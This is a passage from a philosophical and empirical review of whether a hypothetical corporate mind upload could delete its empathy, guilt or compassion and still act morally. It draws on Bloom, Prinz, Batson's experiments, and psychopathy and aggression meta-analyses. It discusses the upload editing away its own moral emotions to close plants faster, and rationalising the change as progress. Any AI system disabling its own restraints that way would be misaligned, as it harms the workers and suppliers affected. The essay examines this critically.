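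The edits also produce almost the opposite of what autistic people describe. Sinclair cared but did not know what to do, whereas an upload after the empathy edit would know exactly what the letter-writers were feeling but share none of their feelings.

Some of Kennett's case survives this. Driver, who sides with Hume on the whole, distinguishes catching another person's feelings from caring about that person. A doctor sorting casualties after a disaster has to damp down the feelings she catches from her patients in order to work, but she still cares about them. Driver thinks that moral agency needs caring, including caring about whether one cares in the right way, and that autistic people have both. She also mentions the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who suggests that some autistic people's concern for rules grows out of a strong desire for order. On either account, somebody can be conscientious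 without sharing much of other people's feelings, which makes the empathy edit look less alarming, but neither account describes a person who acts on reason alone.

Aaltola (2014), in *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, makes a stronger claim for feeling. She treats affective empathy as the baseline tier of moral agency, with reasoning and norms above it. She argues that people with psychopathy can reason but are not moral agents, so reasoning can't be enough. On her account, empathy can still guide people when no victim is in sight, because they can empathise with an imagined observer who is watching and condemning what they do. They know from shared norms what such an observer would condemn. This observer resembles Smith's impartial spectator, except that Aaltola treats the spectator as a product of empathy.

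If affective empathy is the baseline for morality, people might need it only to develop morality, or they might also need it to sustain morality afterward. We can't tell which from Aaltola's argument from psychopathy, because psychopathy begins early in life, whereas an upload would lose its empathy after decades of having it.

### How much moral judgement needs emotion

If editing left an upload unable to tell right from wrong, its reason would have no moral judgments to work from. Nichols's experiment with table manners suggested that losing an emotion might have a similar effect, since people seemed to treat a rule as more than etiquette when breaking it disgusted them. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, thinks this sort of evidence is much weaker than commonly believed.

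Nichols compared people who were easily disgusted with people who weren't, rather than making anyone feel disgust. The two groups gave similar answers when he asked whether the disgusting acts were permissible. Edward Royzman and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a much larger sample and did not find the difference Nichols had reported. They measured disgust two weeks before asking the moral questions so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. They also found that people who condemned the disgusting acts often thought the acts would upset somebody, which is an ordinary reason for calling something wrong.

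Other researchers did set out to cause disgust. They seated people at filthy desks, gave them bitter drinks or hypnotised them to feel a pang of disgust at a particular word, then asked them to judge stories about things like bribery. In one bribery story, the average wrongness rating was about 79 out of 100 among people who had not been made to feel disgust and 91 among those who had. Both groups thought the bribery was wrong, so disgust made the verdict harsher but didn't change it. May reports a meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin that combined 51 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.11, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one only about 53 per cent of the time. The unpublished experiments showed no effect.

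May concludes that most moral judgement comes from reasoning, much of it quick, unconscious and easy to mistake for a gut feeling. For example, people notice whether someone meant to cause a harm or only let it happen, and they reach a verdict before they can say how. An upload that judged this way could probably still do so after losing empathy or guilt.

The experiments differ from the edits, though, because the researchers added a feeling unrelated to the act, while editing an upload would remove feelings about the act. May acknowledges that nobody has found a good way to separate, for example, anger at a theft from the belief that the theft was unjust. He also limits his claim to judgement. He allows that people may need emotion to develop a normal moral sense and to act on it, and his explanation of psychopathy gives emotion a large part in bad conduct. His account therefore suggests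 that an edited upload would probably know that it shouldn't cheat its suppliers, but leaves open whether it would care.

### Whether argument changes what people do

If reason can move people, a good argument should sometimes change how they behave. For a long time there was little evidence either way. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. He found no sign that studying ethics changed behavior overall, but thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

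Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. About half studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied charitable giving. The meat group read an article by James Rachels, who argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that modern farms cause animals a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. They also had the option of watching a video, and then took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charitable giving.

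The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group, while it stayed at 52 per cent in the control group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, a report on the early results, adds that the researchers saw no rebound during the two months for which they had data.

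So something in the lesson led students to give up roughly one in seven of the meals in which they would have bought meat. It may not have been the argument, since the video could have upset them, or the discussion could have made them think that their classmates disapproved of meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore gave another 730 students the article and the discussion, but showed only half of them a film with footage of factory farms. The two halves changed their opinions by about the same amount. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. Among these, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it stayed level in a comparison group who had not had the lesson. The drop may have been bigger among those who saw the film. Overall, the results make it less likely that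 the footage explains the whole effect, but reading about a crowded pig shed may also upset people, because they can picture it.

Ethics professors have spent far longer with moral arguments than any student, yet they seem to behave much like their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments at American universities. They asked about topics such as voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers, for example by sending emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies. The ethicists did not behave better overall. Sixty per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists and 45 per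 cent of the professors outside philosophy had eaten it at their last evening meal, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that the ethicists behaved no better on most questions. The exception was eating meat, which the German-speaking ethicists both disapproved of more and reported doing less.

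Perhaps the students changed because the argument was new to them and they could act on it in a small way at lunch the same day. Professors have had years to get used to falling short, or to find arguments to excuse it. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, and that learning more ethics doesn't change that aim. If that is true of uploads, each member of an executive made up of a thousand copies would mostly compare itself with the other copies.

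All these students and professors had their emotions intact. When an argument changed what they bought, it may have done so by making them feel sorry for animals or guilty about eating meat. So the meat experiments can't show that reasoning works without moral emotions, and the surveys suggest that reasoning often makes little difference even in people who have those emotions.

### An upload that held firm principles before the edit

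Suppose the upload had resolved, before any edit, never to lie to its employees and never to break a contract because the other side was too poor to sue. On the reason view, it should still refuse after the empathy edit or the guilt edit, even when nobody could find out. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who argued that a person can be moral without being prone to guilt, would expect the same. An upload that had never settled on any principles and had relied on feeling bad at the right moments would be in a much worse position.

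Even if reason can sustain morality without guilt, an upload that deleted its guilt could do more harm in total, because it would gain speed while its willingness to do harm stayed about the same.

It also matters why the upload wants the edit. If it feels guilty about closing a plant that it sincerely thinks it must close, it isn't violating its principles, and deleting the guilt should leave them intact. If it feels guilty because it is breaking its word, the guilt is a response to violating its principles. Deleting that guilt so that it could keep breaking its word would show that its principles weren't controlling its behavior even before the edit. An upload in a hurry might have trouble telling these cases apart, and it would have a motive to decide that its own case was the harmless one.

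Kant would probably have advised against removing an upload's empathy. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which Bollard quotes, he says people have an indirect duty to cultivate their compassionate feelings. They should seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them, because nature gave us these feelings "to do what the representation of duty alone might not accomplish". Bollard adds that feelings help people notice when a principle applies. Someone tempted to lie has to realise that lying is a moral question before they can ask whether everyone could do it.

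An upload could try to replace that alarm with a procedure. Before the edit, it could list which decisions it would refuse to take and which would need a slow review, and have a copy check every closure against the list. This should work fairly well for a rule against lying, since the upload would know when it was saying something false. It would work less well for a principle like treating suppliers fairly, because the upload would have to judge each time what was fair, and after the edit it would no longer feel uncomfortable deciding in its own favour.

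## The case that empathy misleads and its loss could reduce harm

Moral rationalists think an upload could lose its empathy and still behave well. If empathy misleads, the upload might behave better without it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom have both argued that empathy misleads humans, each in a work titled *Against Empathy* (2011 and 2016, respectively), though neither wants people to stop caring about one another.

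### What Bloom and Prinz would keep

Bloom argues against affective empathy, not cognitive empathy, and wants people to rely more on compassion. He agrees with Hume that people need some motive besides reason, and lists guilt, shame and concern for one's reputation among the motives they would still have without empathy. So his argument supports the empathy edit at most. The guilt edit would remove one of his substitutes for empathy, and the full edit would remove compassion, the main one.

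Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes people kinder to whoever it falls on, but it falls on only one or two people at a time, usually people who are close by, attractive or similar to oneself. *Is empathy overrated?* (2017), an extract from his book, gives the example of the 2012 Sandy Hook shooting, in which 20 children and six adults died at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Strangers sent so many toys that the town had to recruit hundreds of volunteers to store them, and people in much poorer places sent money to Newtown, which is fairly rich. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year than at Sandy Hook. Bloom, a white professor and father from Connecticut, admits that he had never thought about the Chicago children until he looked up the figure.

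Empathy also requires a particular person to feel for. Bloom imagines a faulty vaccine that makes an eight-year-old girl extremely sick, in a case where stopping the vaccine programme would cause a dozen other children to die. People can empathize with the girl but not with the dozen, because nobody knows which children would die. An upload that runs a company would face this problem constantly. Workers at a closing plant write letters, but the people the company could hire elsewhere with the money don't, because they don't know the decision affects them.

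Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of emotions, but he thinks Hume chose the wrong ones. If you see a pickpocket rob a woman who doesn't notice, you get angry at the thief, although the woman has no distress for you to share. Prinz thinks that anger, disgust, guilt and admiration are the most important emotions in morality, and that children can learn them without empathy. A child who hits someone may lose a privilege, see that her parents are furious and fear that they will love her less. These experiences can teach her to feel bad about hitting even if she never thinks about the victim.

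Prinz also thinks that empathy is inherently biased, because its function is to align two people in a close relationship. Guilt and anger are directed at kinds of act, such as stealing or torture, so distance affects them less. Hume hoped that people could correct their partiality by taking a "general point of view". Prinz replies that they rarely do, probably because empathy stops them, and that the best hope for the general point of view may be "the extirpation of empathy". An upload that followed his advice would remove its empathy but would be very reluctant to remove its guilt.

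### The girl on the waiting list

Both writers rely on experiments that the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues reported in 1995. In one, students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fatally ill girl who, unknown to them, was fictitious. A treatment could have made the rest of her life easier, but she was on a waiting list behind children who had waited longer or were in greater need. The researchers asked some students to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt, then gave them all the chance to move her to the front, ahead of these children. About a third of the objective listeners did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

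In a companion experiment, participants decided which of two other people would get the more pleasant task. When researchers led participants to feel empathy for one of the two, they often favoured that person, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy led some of them to act against a sound principle they held, which counts against the view that an upload's principles would work best with its feelings intact.

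It is doubtful, though, that affective empathy made students move Sheri up the list. Batson and colleagues defined empathy as an emotional response that is focused on another person and fits that person's welfare. In a companion chapter, *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011), Prinz remarks that "concern" might be a better word for this, and it is close to what Bloom calls compassion and wants people to keep. Imagining how Sheri felt probably made students both share her feelings and care about her more, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects. If students moved her up because they cared about her, an upload would be just as likely to do so after the empathy edit.

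In a commentary on Bloom, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) also argue that many of the studies he cites against empathy measured something more like compassion. Bloom had called compassion "a better prod to moral action" in *Empathy and Its Discontents* (2017), but they argue that it is just as biased. They think neither empathy nor compassion is any good as a guide without deliberate analysis.

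Calculation doesn't cure every bias either. People tend to prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300, and Västfjäll and colleagues attribute this to a bad cost-benefit analysis, in which people focus on the proportion saved instead of the number. An upload with no feelings for its employees could make the same mistake about jobs.

### One victim or many

For years the standard evidence that empathy is insensitive to numbers was the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars for filling in a survey and invited them to donate some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read about food shortages affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14.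 When the researchers put the statistics next to Rokia's story, the average fell to $1.43.

The effect has not held up well. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) tested a version with hypothetical donations. Which appeal people read explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in what they said they would give, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 effects had found only a very small correlation (r = 0.05). In a signed peer review, Feldman reports that when he and his co-authors reanalysed those studies and corrected for publication bias, the estimate fell to r = 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

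A related result also failed to replicate. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, found that identifying a victim increased donations only when there was a single victim, and attributed this to empathic emotions. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans and found them no more willing to contribute for a single identified victim than for a single unidentified one.

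People may treat hypothetical money differently from real money, so Maier and colleagues haven't shown that Rokia would get no special treatment when the donations are real. But Bloom can no longer rely much on the claim that a name and a face make people favour one person over many. He can still say that people ignore numbers, and the failed replication supports him on that, because if people would give the same for one girl as for millions, the number in need isn't affecting how much they give. But the replications remove the reason to blame empathy, since donors seem to neglect the numbers whether or not the appeal gives them someone to feel for.

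### Whose side empathy takes

The evidence that people empathise more with their own side is stronger. Prinz cites a brain-imaging study in which white and Chinese participants each responded more to the pain of their own group. Bloom describes another in which male football fans watched a man receive electric shocks. When the man supported their team, some of the brain areas that respond to one's own pain became active. When he supported the rival team, that response shrank, and areas associated with pleasure became active.

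Such empathy may also make people treat outsiders worse. Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe (2017) tested this in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*. They asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans, and measured each person's empathy for the in-group, empathy for the out-group and general empathic concern. People who felt more empathy for outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to see them harmed, while the opposite was true of people who felt more empathy for their own group, even when the researchers held general concern constant.

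A rough way to put this is

willingness to harm outsiders = k − a × O + b × I,

where O is empathy for outsiders, I is empathy for one's own group, k is whatever willingness comes from elsewhere, and a and b are positive. The empathy edit would set both O and I to zero. That makes outsiders safer only if b × I was larger than a × O beforehand. For a nationalist it may well be. For an upload that reads letters from ruined suppliers and puts off the next closure because of them, O is doing the work, and removing it would make the suppliers worse off. The study compared different people at one time, so this calculation stretches it a long way, but it does show why nobody can say that less empathy means less prejudice without asking whom the empathy was for.

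Empathy might also make people attack on a victim's behalf. Bloom and his colleagues told participants a fictional story about captors torturing and killing journalists in Egypt or Kenya, then asked how the American government should respond. The options ranged from doing nothing to air strikes and a ground invasion, and more empathic participants wanted more force. Bloom thinks politicians exploit this when they tell stories about victims to build support for a war.

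That study measured opinions, but *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, 2014) examined behaviour. About 160 participants learned about a student who was short of money and was going to compete with a stranger for a cash prize. They chose how much hot sauce the stranger would have to swallow, which would presumably distract the stranger. The stranger had done nothing wrong. The researchers led some participants to feel empathy for the student, and some of these chose a larger dose, depending on which variants of the oxytocin and vasopressin receptor genes they carried and, in one case, on how distressed the student seemed. Results that depend on a single gene variant in a small sample often fail to replicate, so this is suggestive at best. Still, it illustrates how a manager might harm a competitor for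 the sake of its own worried staff.

Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply to Bloom in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that empathy doesn't start this sort of aggression. They argue that people have a tit-for-tat disposition, which makes them want to punish anyone who harms those they care about. In their view, empathy with the victim amplifies the anger, while empathy with the offender restrains it. This explains revenge better than it explains the hot sauce, since the stranger had done nothing to deserve it. If they are right about revenge, an upload without empathy could still be vindictive because the tit-for-tat disposition would remain, but empathy would no longer amplify or restrain its anger.

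### Whether less empathy makes an agent more impartial

Nearly all of Bloom's cases concern how people divide help among others, such as between Sheri and the children ahead of her, or between Newtown and Chicago. An upload also has to weigh its own aims against everyone else's, and there the same bias can have the opposite effect.

Suppose the upload has to close one of two plants. Its compassion gives each worker who would lose their job a weight of 1, and its affective empathy adds 150 for any worker whose letter it has read. Plant A has 200 workers, one of whom has written to the upload, so closing A counts as 350. Plant B has 300 workers, none of whom has written, so closing B counts as 300. The upload closes B and puts an extra 100 people out of work because of one letter. The empathy edit would remove the extra 150, so closing A would count as only 200 and the upload would close A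 instead.

Now suppose the upload doesn't have to close either plant, but closing A would bring the company a gain that the upload weighs at 250. Before the edit, the upload keeps A open, because the letter raises A's weight to 350. After the edit, A counts as 200, so the upload closes it and 200 people lose their jobs. The edit has made the upload impartial between its workers but also more willing to harm them.

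*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about donors, that even biased empathy affects whether people give anything at all. The upload in the story wants the edit so that it can close plants faster, and in that situation empathy's bias is most likely to be protecting somebody.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane et al., 2018) provides some indirect evidence on whether compassion would become more impartial without empathy, and so make up for its loss. The paper is about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally. Psychologists had often measured utilitarian thinking by asking whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Kahane and colleagues object that one person might say yes reluctantly, out of concern for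 all six people, while another might say yes because they don't much mind killing someone.

So they built a questionnaire with two scales. One measures instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt an innocent person to help several others. The other measures impartial beneficence, the belief that people should make large sacrifices for strangers. One of its items says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to somebody whose kidneys are failing, since we can live with one. In ordinary people the two scales were only weakly correlated. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, while those with more empathic concern scored lower on it and higher on impartial beneficence.

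Colder people were more willing to sacrifice others but did not feel more obliged to strangers, as they should have if coldness led to impartial concern. This matters for an upload because a callous executive and a conscientious one can give the same speech about hard choices and the greater good, and a mind that had just made itself more callous might sincerely mistake the change for moral progress.

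However, the correlations don't settle what the empathy edit would do. Empathic concern is compassion, so the correlations are stronger evidence against the full edit, which Bloom would reject anyway. The people with psychopathic traits may also have differed from the others in many ways besides their lack of feeling.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people do what that questionnaire item describes. The neuroscientist Abigail Marsh studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. If affective empathy limited people's concern to family and friends, these donors should have less of it than most people, or at least no more.

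People who donate a kidney to a stranger seem to have more affective empathy than most. In 2014 Marsh and colleagues compared 19 of these donors with 20 people who had not donated. The donors' right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threat and to other people's fear, was larger on average and reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the reverse. In a later experiment, her group applied painful pressure to participants' thumbnails and had them watch a stranger undergo the same. The donors' brains responded more similarly to the stranger's pain and their own than non-donors' brains did. A scan can't show what somebody feels, but this is about as close as brain imaging comes to measuring affective empathy.

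The donors could still be an exception, with unusually strong empathy that also extends to strangers. Law and colleagues, including Marsh, compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers with 119 effective altruists and 176 ordinary people. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and some of its members share Bloom's suspicion of empathy. The donors scored higher than ordinary people on empathic concern and lower on psychopathy. The effective altruists scored higher on most tests of reasoning, but they were no more empathic than ordinary people and were worse at identifying emotions in written statements.

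The effective altruists reported giving 15.5 per cent of their income to charity and the donors 10.5 per cent, both much more than the ordinary participants gave. Over 16 choices between a more and a less effective charity, both groups also picked the more effective one more often than the ordinary participants did. This was more surprising for the donors, who, when asked directly, reported caring less about effectiveness than the ordinary participants did.

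Bloom's view gets some support from effective altruists, who show that people can be very generous to strangers without unusual empathy. But they had about as much empathic concern as most people, so we can't infer from them how someone with none would behave. Among effective altruists, those who scored higher on a combined measure of empathy were also more generous in a task with money at stake and chose effective charities more often. In the analysis that allowed empathy and reasoning to interact, greater empathy was not associated with significantly less generosity or impartiality in any of the three groups. But effective altruists who were better at reasoning reported donating a smaller share of their income and volunteering less. Law and colleagues suggest this may be because they thought harder about what else they could do with the money.

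These are correlations among people who volunteered for a study. The combined measure averages empathic concern, the ability to recognise and describe one's own emotions, and low psychopathy, none of which is affective empathy in Bloom's sense. So the survey weakens the general idea that warm people are partial and cool people are fair, but the brain studies are better evidence about shared feeling, though they tested far fewer people. The kidney donors make it hard to believe that affective empathy has to be parochial. Most people's affective empathy could still be parochial enough to do net harm, and Bloom's examples are some evidence that it is.

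### Guiding empathy instead of deleting it

Persson and Savulescu accept most of what Bloom and Prinz say about bias but reject their remedy. They think both writers misdescribe empathy. When you empathise with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer, you imagine being him and feeling his pain, but your own thumb doesn't hurt. Sometimes this happens automatically, and then it favours people who are close and familiar. But people can also deliberately empathise with somebody they would otherwise have ignored, which tends to make them care more about that person.

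Persson and Savulescu compare this with looking after one's own future. A smoker dreads a pain that is coming this afternoon but barely thinks about lung cancer in thirty years. He should make himself picture the cancer rather than stop picturing his future suffering altogether. Similarly, someone who can't feel for a crowd can pick one member at random, imagine that person's situation vividly, and then remind themselves that everybody else is just as real. They admit that this never corrects the bias completely.

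An upload could have its copies read letters from suppliers chosen at random, including those who wrote only when asked. Bloom says that nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at once, but a thousand copies could empathise with a thousand people. This would correct some of empathy's narrow focus without editing the upload. It would also slow the company down further, which the upload was trying to avoid.

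Their main worry about deleting empathy is that there might be nothing to replace it. Compassion, they argue, favours the near, the familiar and the single victim just as empathy does, and the obvious explanation is that compassion gets its force from empathy. If so, removing empathy would gradually weaken compassion too. Prinz disagrees. He thinks concern depends on believing that someone is in trouble and doesn't require feeling what they feel, since we can worry about an addict who is enjoying his latest hit. Whether compassion could survive without empathy is an empirical question, and the shared biases are weak evidence about it, because attention could produce them in both.

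Persson and Savulescu also concede a point that supports Bloom. Someone who grabs a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus has no time to imagine anything. They suggest that such a person acts from a habit of helping formed by past empathising. An upload would keep such habits after the edit, so it might go on behaving decently in familiar situations for quite a while. The danger would come in cases that no human manager has ever faced, where it would have no habit to rely on.

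Persson and Savulescu quote Bloom on how he would genetically engineer a child. He would be wary of removing empathy, and would instead make sure that reason could shape, direct and override it. This is the closest either critic comes to discussing an upload's choice about whether to delete its empathy, and Bloom, the best-known opponent of empathy, doesn't choose deletion. Persson and Savulescu reply that he is simply describing reflective empathy. They grant that people may devise the fairest policies without empathy, but doubt that people without it would be motivated enough to follow them.

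An upload might be able to give itself roughly what Bloom wanted for the child, a control over its own empathy. It could turn its empathy down when choosing between plant A and plant B, and back up when asking whether to close a plant at all. But it would have to decide for itself which question it was facing, and it might favor the answer that let it get on with its work.

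## How much harm people with little empathy or remorse do

If moral emotions are the main thing that stops people from hurting one another, people with very little empathy or remorse should do far more harm than everyone else. Researchers usually look for such people among those with psychopathy, which they often measure with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. The checklist also counts many things other than missing emotions, which limits what we can infer from it about an edited upload.

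### What Hare's checklist counts

An assessor interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital file and scores 20 items. Each item gets 0 if it doesn't apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. Many researchers call a person psychopathic at 30 or above, though some use a cutoff of 25. Any cutoff is a convention, because psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree.

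*Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions that used the German version of the checklist, divides 18 of the items into four groups, which psychologists call facets:

| Facet | Items |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| Affective | lack of remorse or guilt, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
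| Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off other people, no realistic long-term goals |
| Antisocial | poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the conditions of release, many kinds of crime |

The interpersonal and affective facets form Factor 1, and the lifestyle and antisocial facets form Factor 2. The two remaining items, about casual sex and short marriages, count only towards the total score.

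The guilt edit would add at most two points to an upload's score, for lack of remorse. The full edit would add four, or perhaps six if an assessor thought the upload's remaining emotions were shallow, which is still far below 30. Even someone with full marks on Factor 1 and on both leftover items has only 20 points, and would need at least ten more from items such as impulsivity and a juvenile record.

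People who count as psychopathic on this checklist are reckless as well as callous, and many have been in trouble since childhood. An upload that edited out its guilt would not also become reckless. Studies of these people make the edit look more dangerous than it is if recklessness causes most of the harm they do. But if callousness causes most of it, a patient upload might do more harm than they do.

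### How dangerous high scorers are

Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo reviewed 33 meta-analyses in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*. Their main estimate, based on 17 results from ten of these meta-analyses and about 77,000 people, was a correlation of r = 0.28 between psychopathy and dangerousness. They defined dangerousness broadly, to include reoffending, breaking prison rules, self-reported aggression and aggression in laboratory tasks.

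One way to picture a correlation is to choose two people at random and ask how often the one who is higher on the first measure is also higher on the second. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. When r is 0 this is a coin toss. When r is 0.28, the more psychopathic of the two people is also the more dangerous about 59 per cent of the time.

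Other predictors of violence don't do much better than psychopathy. Gillespie and colleagues note that criminal history typically has a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 with later offending, and that tools designed to predict offending reach about 0.30 to 0.40. Psychopathy still leaves about 92 per cent of the variation in dangerousness unexplained.

The setting also matters. In *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of a Mexican prison, a prisoner who had been violent scored higher than one who hadn't about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier research on violence in institutions had found effects equivalent to 58 to 65 per cent.

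### Which items predict violence

These figures treat psychopathy as a single score, whether it comes from Hare's checklist or from a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact with antisocial behavior…*, separated the checklist's two factors. They pooled 32 results covering 10,555 people and asked how well each factor predicts violence when the other stays constant. They also asked whether callousness multiplies the danger from recklessness. In symbols, their model was roughly

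violence = a × F1 + b × F2 + c × (F1 × F2),

where F1 and F2 are a person's scores on the two factors, and c is above zero if each makes the other worse.

Factor 2 had an effect of d = 0.40, which means a violent person would score higher on it than a non-violent one about 61 per cent of the time. For Factor 1, the effect was d = 0.11, or about 53 per cent. Callousness therefore added slightly to the risk of violence. The interaction between the two factors was zero, so callousness added no more risk in reckless people than in careful ones.

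A newer meta-analysis of teenagers, *The four facets of the Psychopathy Checklist, Youth Version and recidivism* (Braga, Castro Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern. It pooled 16 samples of young people followed over time. Only the lifestyle and antisocial facets predicted both violent and general reoffending, and the highest of these correlations was 0.24.

This is less reassuring than it seems about an upload that would lose its remorse without becoming reckless, because Factor 2 is partly a criminal record, and people who have often been violent tend to be violent again. If callousness helped to produce the record, holding the record constant hides some of the effect of callousness. Suppose a boy who feels no remorse starts robbing his classmates at 13 and is still robbing people at 30. The checklist counts the early robberies under the antisocial facet. In an analysis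 like the one by Kennealy and colleagues, his delinquency would then predict the later robberies, and his lack of remorse would add little to the prediction, even if it was the reason he started.

Researchers haven't settled whether antisocial conduct is part of psychopathy or a consequence of it. Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2014) list this among several basic disputes in the field that they call "hardly quibbles". *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* describes a version of the checklist that leaves out almost all the items about crime, on the theory that crime is a consequence of psychopathy.

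Most of this research also concerns a kind of violence that an upload running a company would have little use for. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* found no relation between the interpersonal facet and aggression, but it mostly measured reactive aggression, which is lashing out when provoked. It also notes that earlier research had linked the same facet to instrumental violence, which people use to get something they want. Ruining a supplier to save money is much more like instrumental violence, so the results for Factor 1 may be weak partly because the studies mostly measured reactive aggression.

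The pooled results favour Factor 2 as the better predictor, and they are better evidence than any single study. Some researchers, however, dispute that Factor 1 is such a weak predictor. *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* calls it strongly predictive of violence, but acknowledges that studies disagree about which factor predicts better.

### Empathy, aggression and crime

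Other researchers have compared aggression directly with empathy rather than psychopathy. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) pooled 106 results from students, offenders and other adults. The correlation was −0.11, so if you choose two people at random, the less empathic one is the more aggressive about 53 or 54 per cent of the time. The link was strongest for verbal aggression (−0.20) and weaker for physical (−0.12) and sexual aggression (−0.09). The result surprised the researchers, because many treatment programmes for violent offenders try to teach empathy.

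A second meta-analysis from the same year, *The relation between empathy and offending* (Van Langen and colleagues, 2014), compared offenders with non-offenders in 38 studies with 6,631 participants. It found that offenders had less of both kinds of empathy, but the gap was larger for cognitive empathy (d = 0.43) than for affective empathy (d = 0.19). A non-offender would outscore an offender on cognitive empathy about 62 per cent of the time, and on affective empathy about 55 per cent of the time.

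None of the four edits changes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think, so an edited upload would not have the deficit most typical of offenders, but it could still be dangerous. People who are bad at this may get into more fights and misread more situations, and they may also be easier to catch. An upload that wanted to hurt people would be better at it if it understood them. In the formula for expected harm, cognitive empathy may lower the chance that an agent attempts something harmful, but it can also raise the chance that the attempt succeeds.

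The largest of these studies, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), helps explain why the findings for psychopathy and crime differ so much. It pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people and analysed the two separately. Groups with a history of antisocial conduct scored 0.43 standard deviations below their comparison groups in cognitive empathy, but only 0.11 below in affective empathy. Groups high in psychopathy had a larger gap in affective empathy (0.40) than in cognitive empathy (0.22).

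The typical offender seems to share other people's feelings almost as much as anyone else does. This is a problem for the restraint view. If affective empathy were the main thing keeping ordinary people from crime, offenders should have clearly less of it, but a gap of 0.11 means that a non-offender would have more of it than an offender only about 53 per cent of the time. Compassion and guilt could still be what restrains people, but the studies of empathy don't measure guilt, and they rarely separate compassion from shared feeling. Many of them use the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with a scale for empathic concern, or compassion, which researchers often report as affective empathy. So nobody can tell from these figures whether the empathy edit would be safer than the full edit.

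Research on young people hints that removing empathy or guilt would make powerful uploads more dangerous. *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) pooled 192 results from children and adolescents. Correlations between empathy and aggression ranged from −0.06 to −0.26. For callous-unemotional traits, which include lack of guilt and not caring about other people's feelings, they ranged from 0.30 to 0.37. This means that, of two children chosen at random, the more callous one would be the more aggressive roughly 60 per cent of the time.

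The full edit would produce something like that whole bundle, while the empathy edit would leave guilt and compassion in place. Losing several moral emotions at once is probably worse than losing one, though part of the difference may come from the questionnaires. Asking whether a child cares about hurting people is close to asking whether the child hurts people, and a parent who has watched the child bully others will probably answer both questions the same way.

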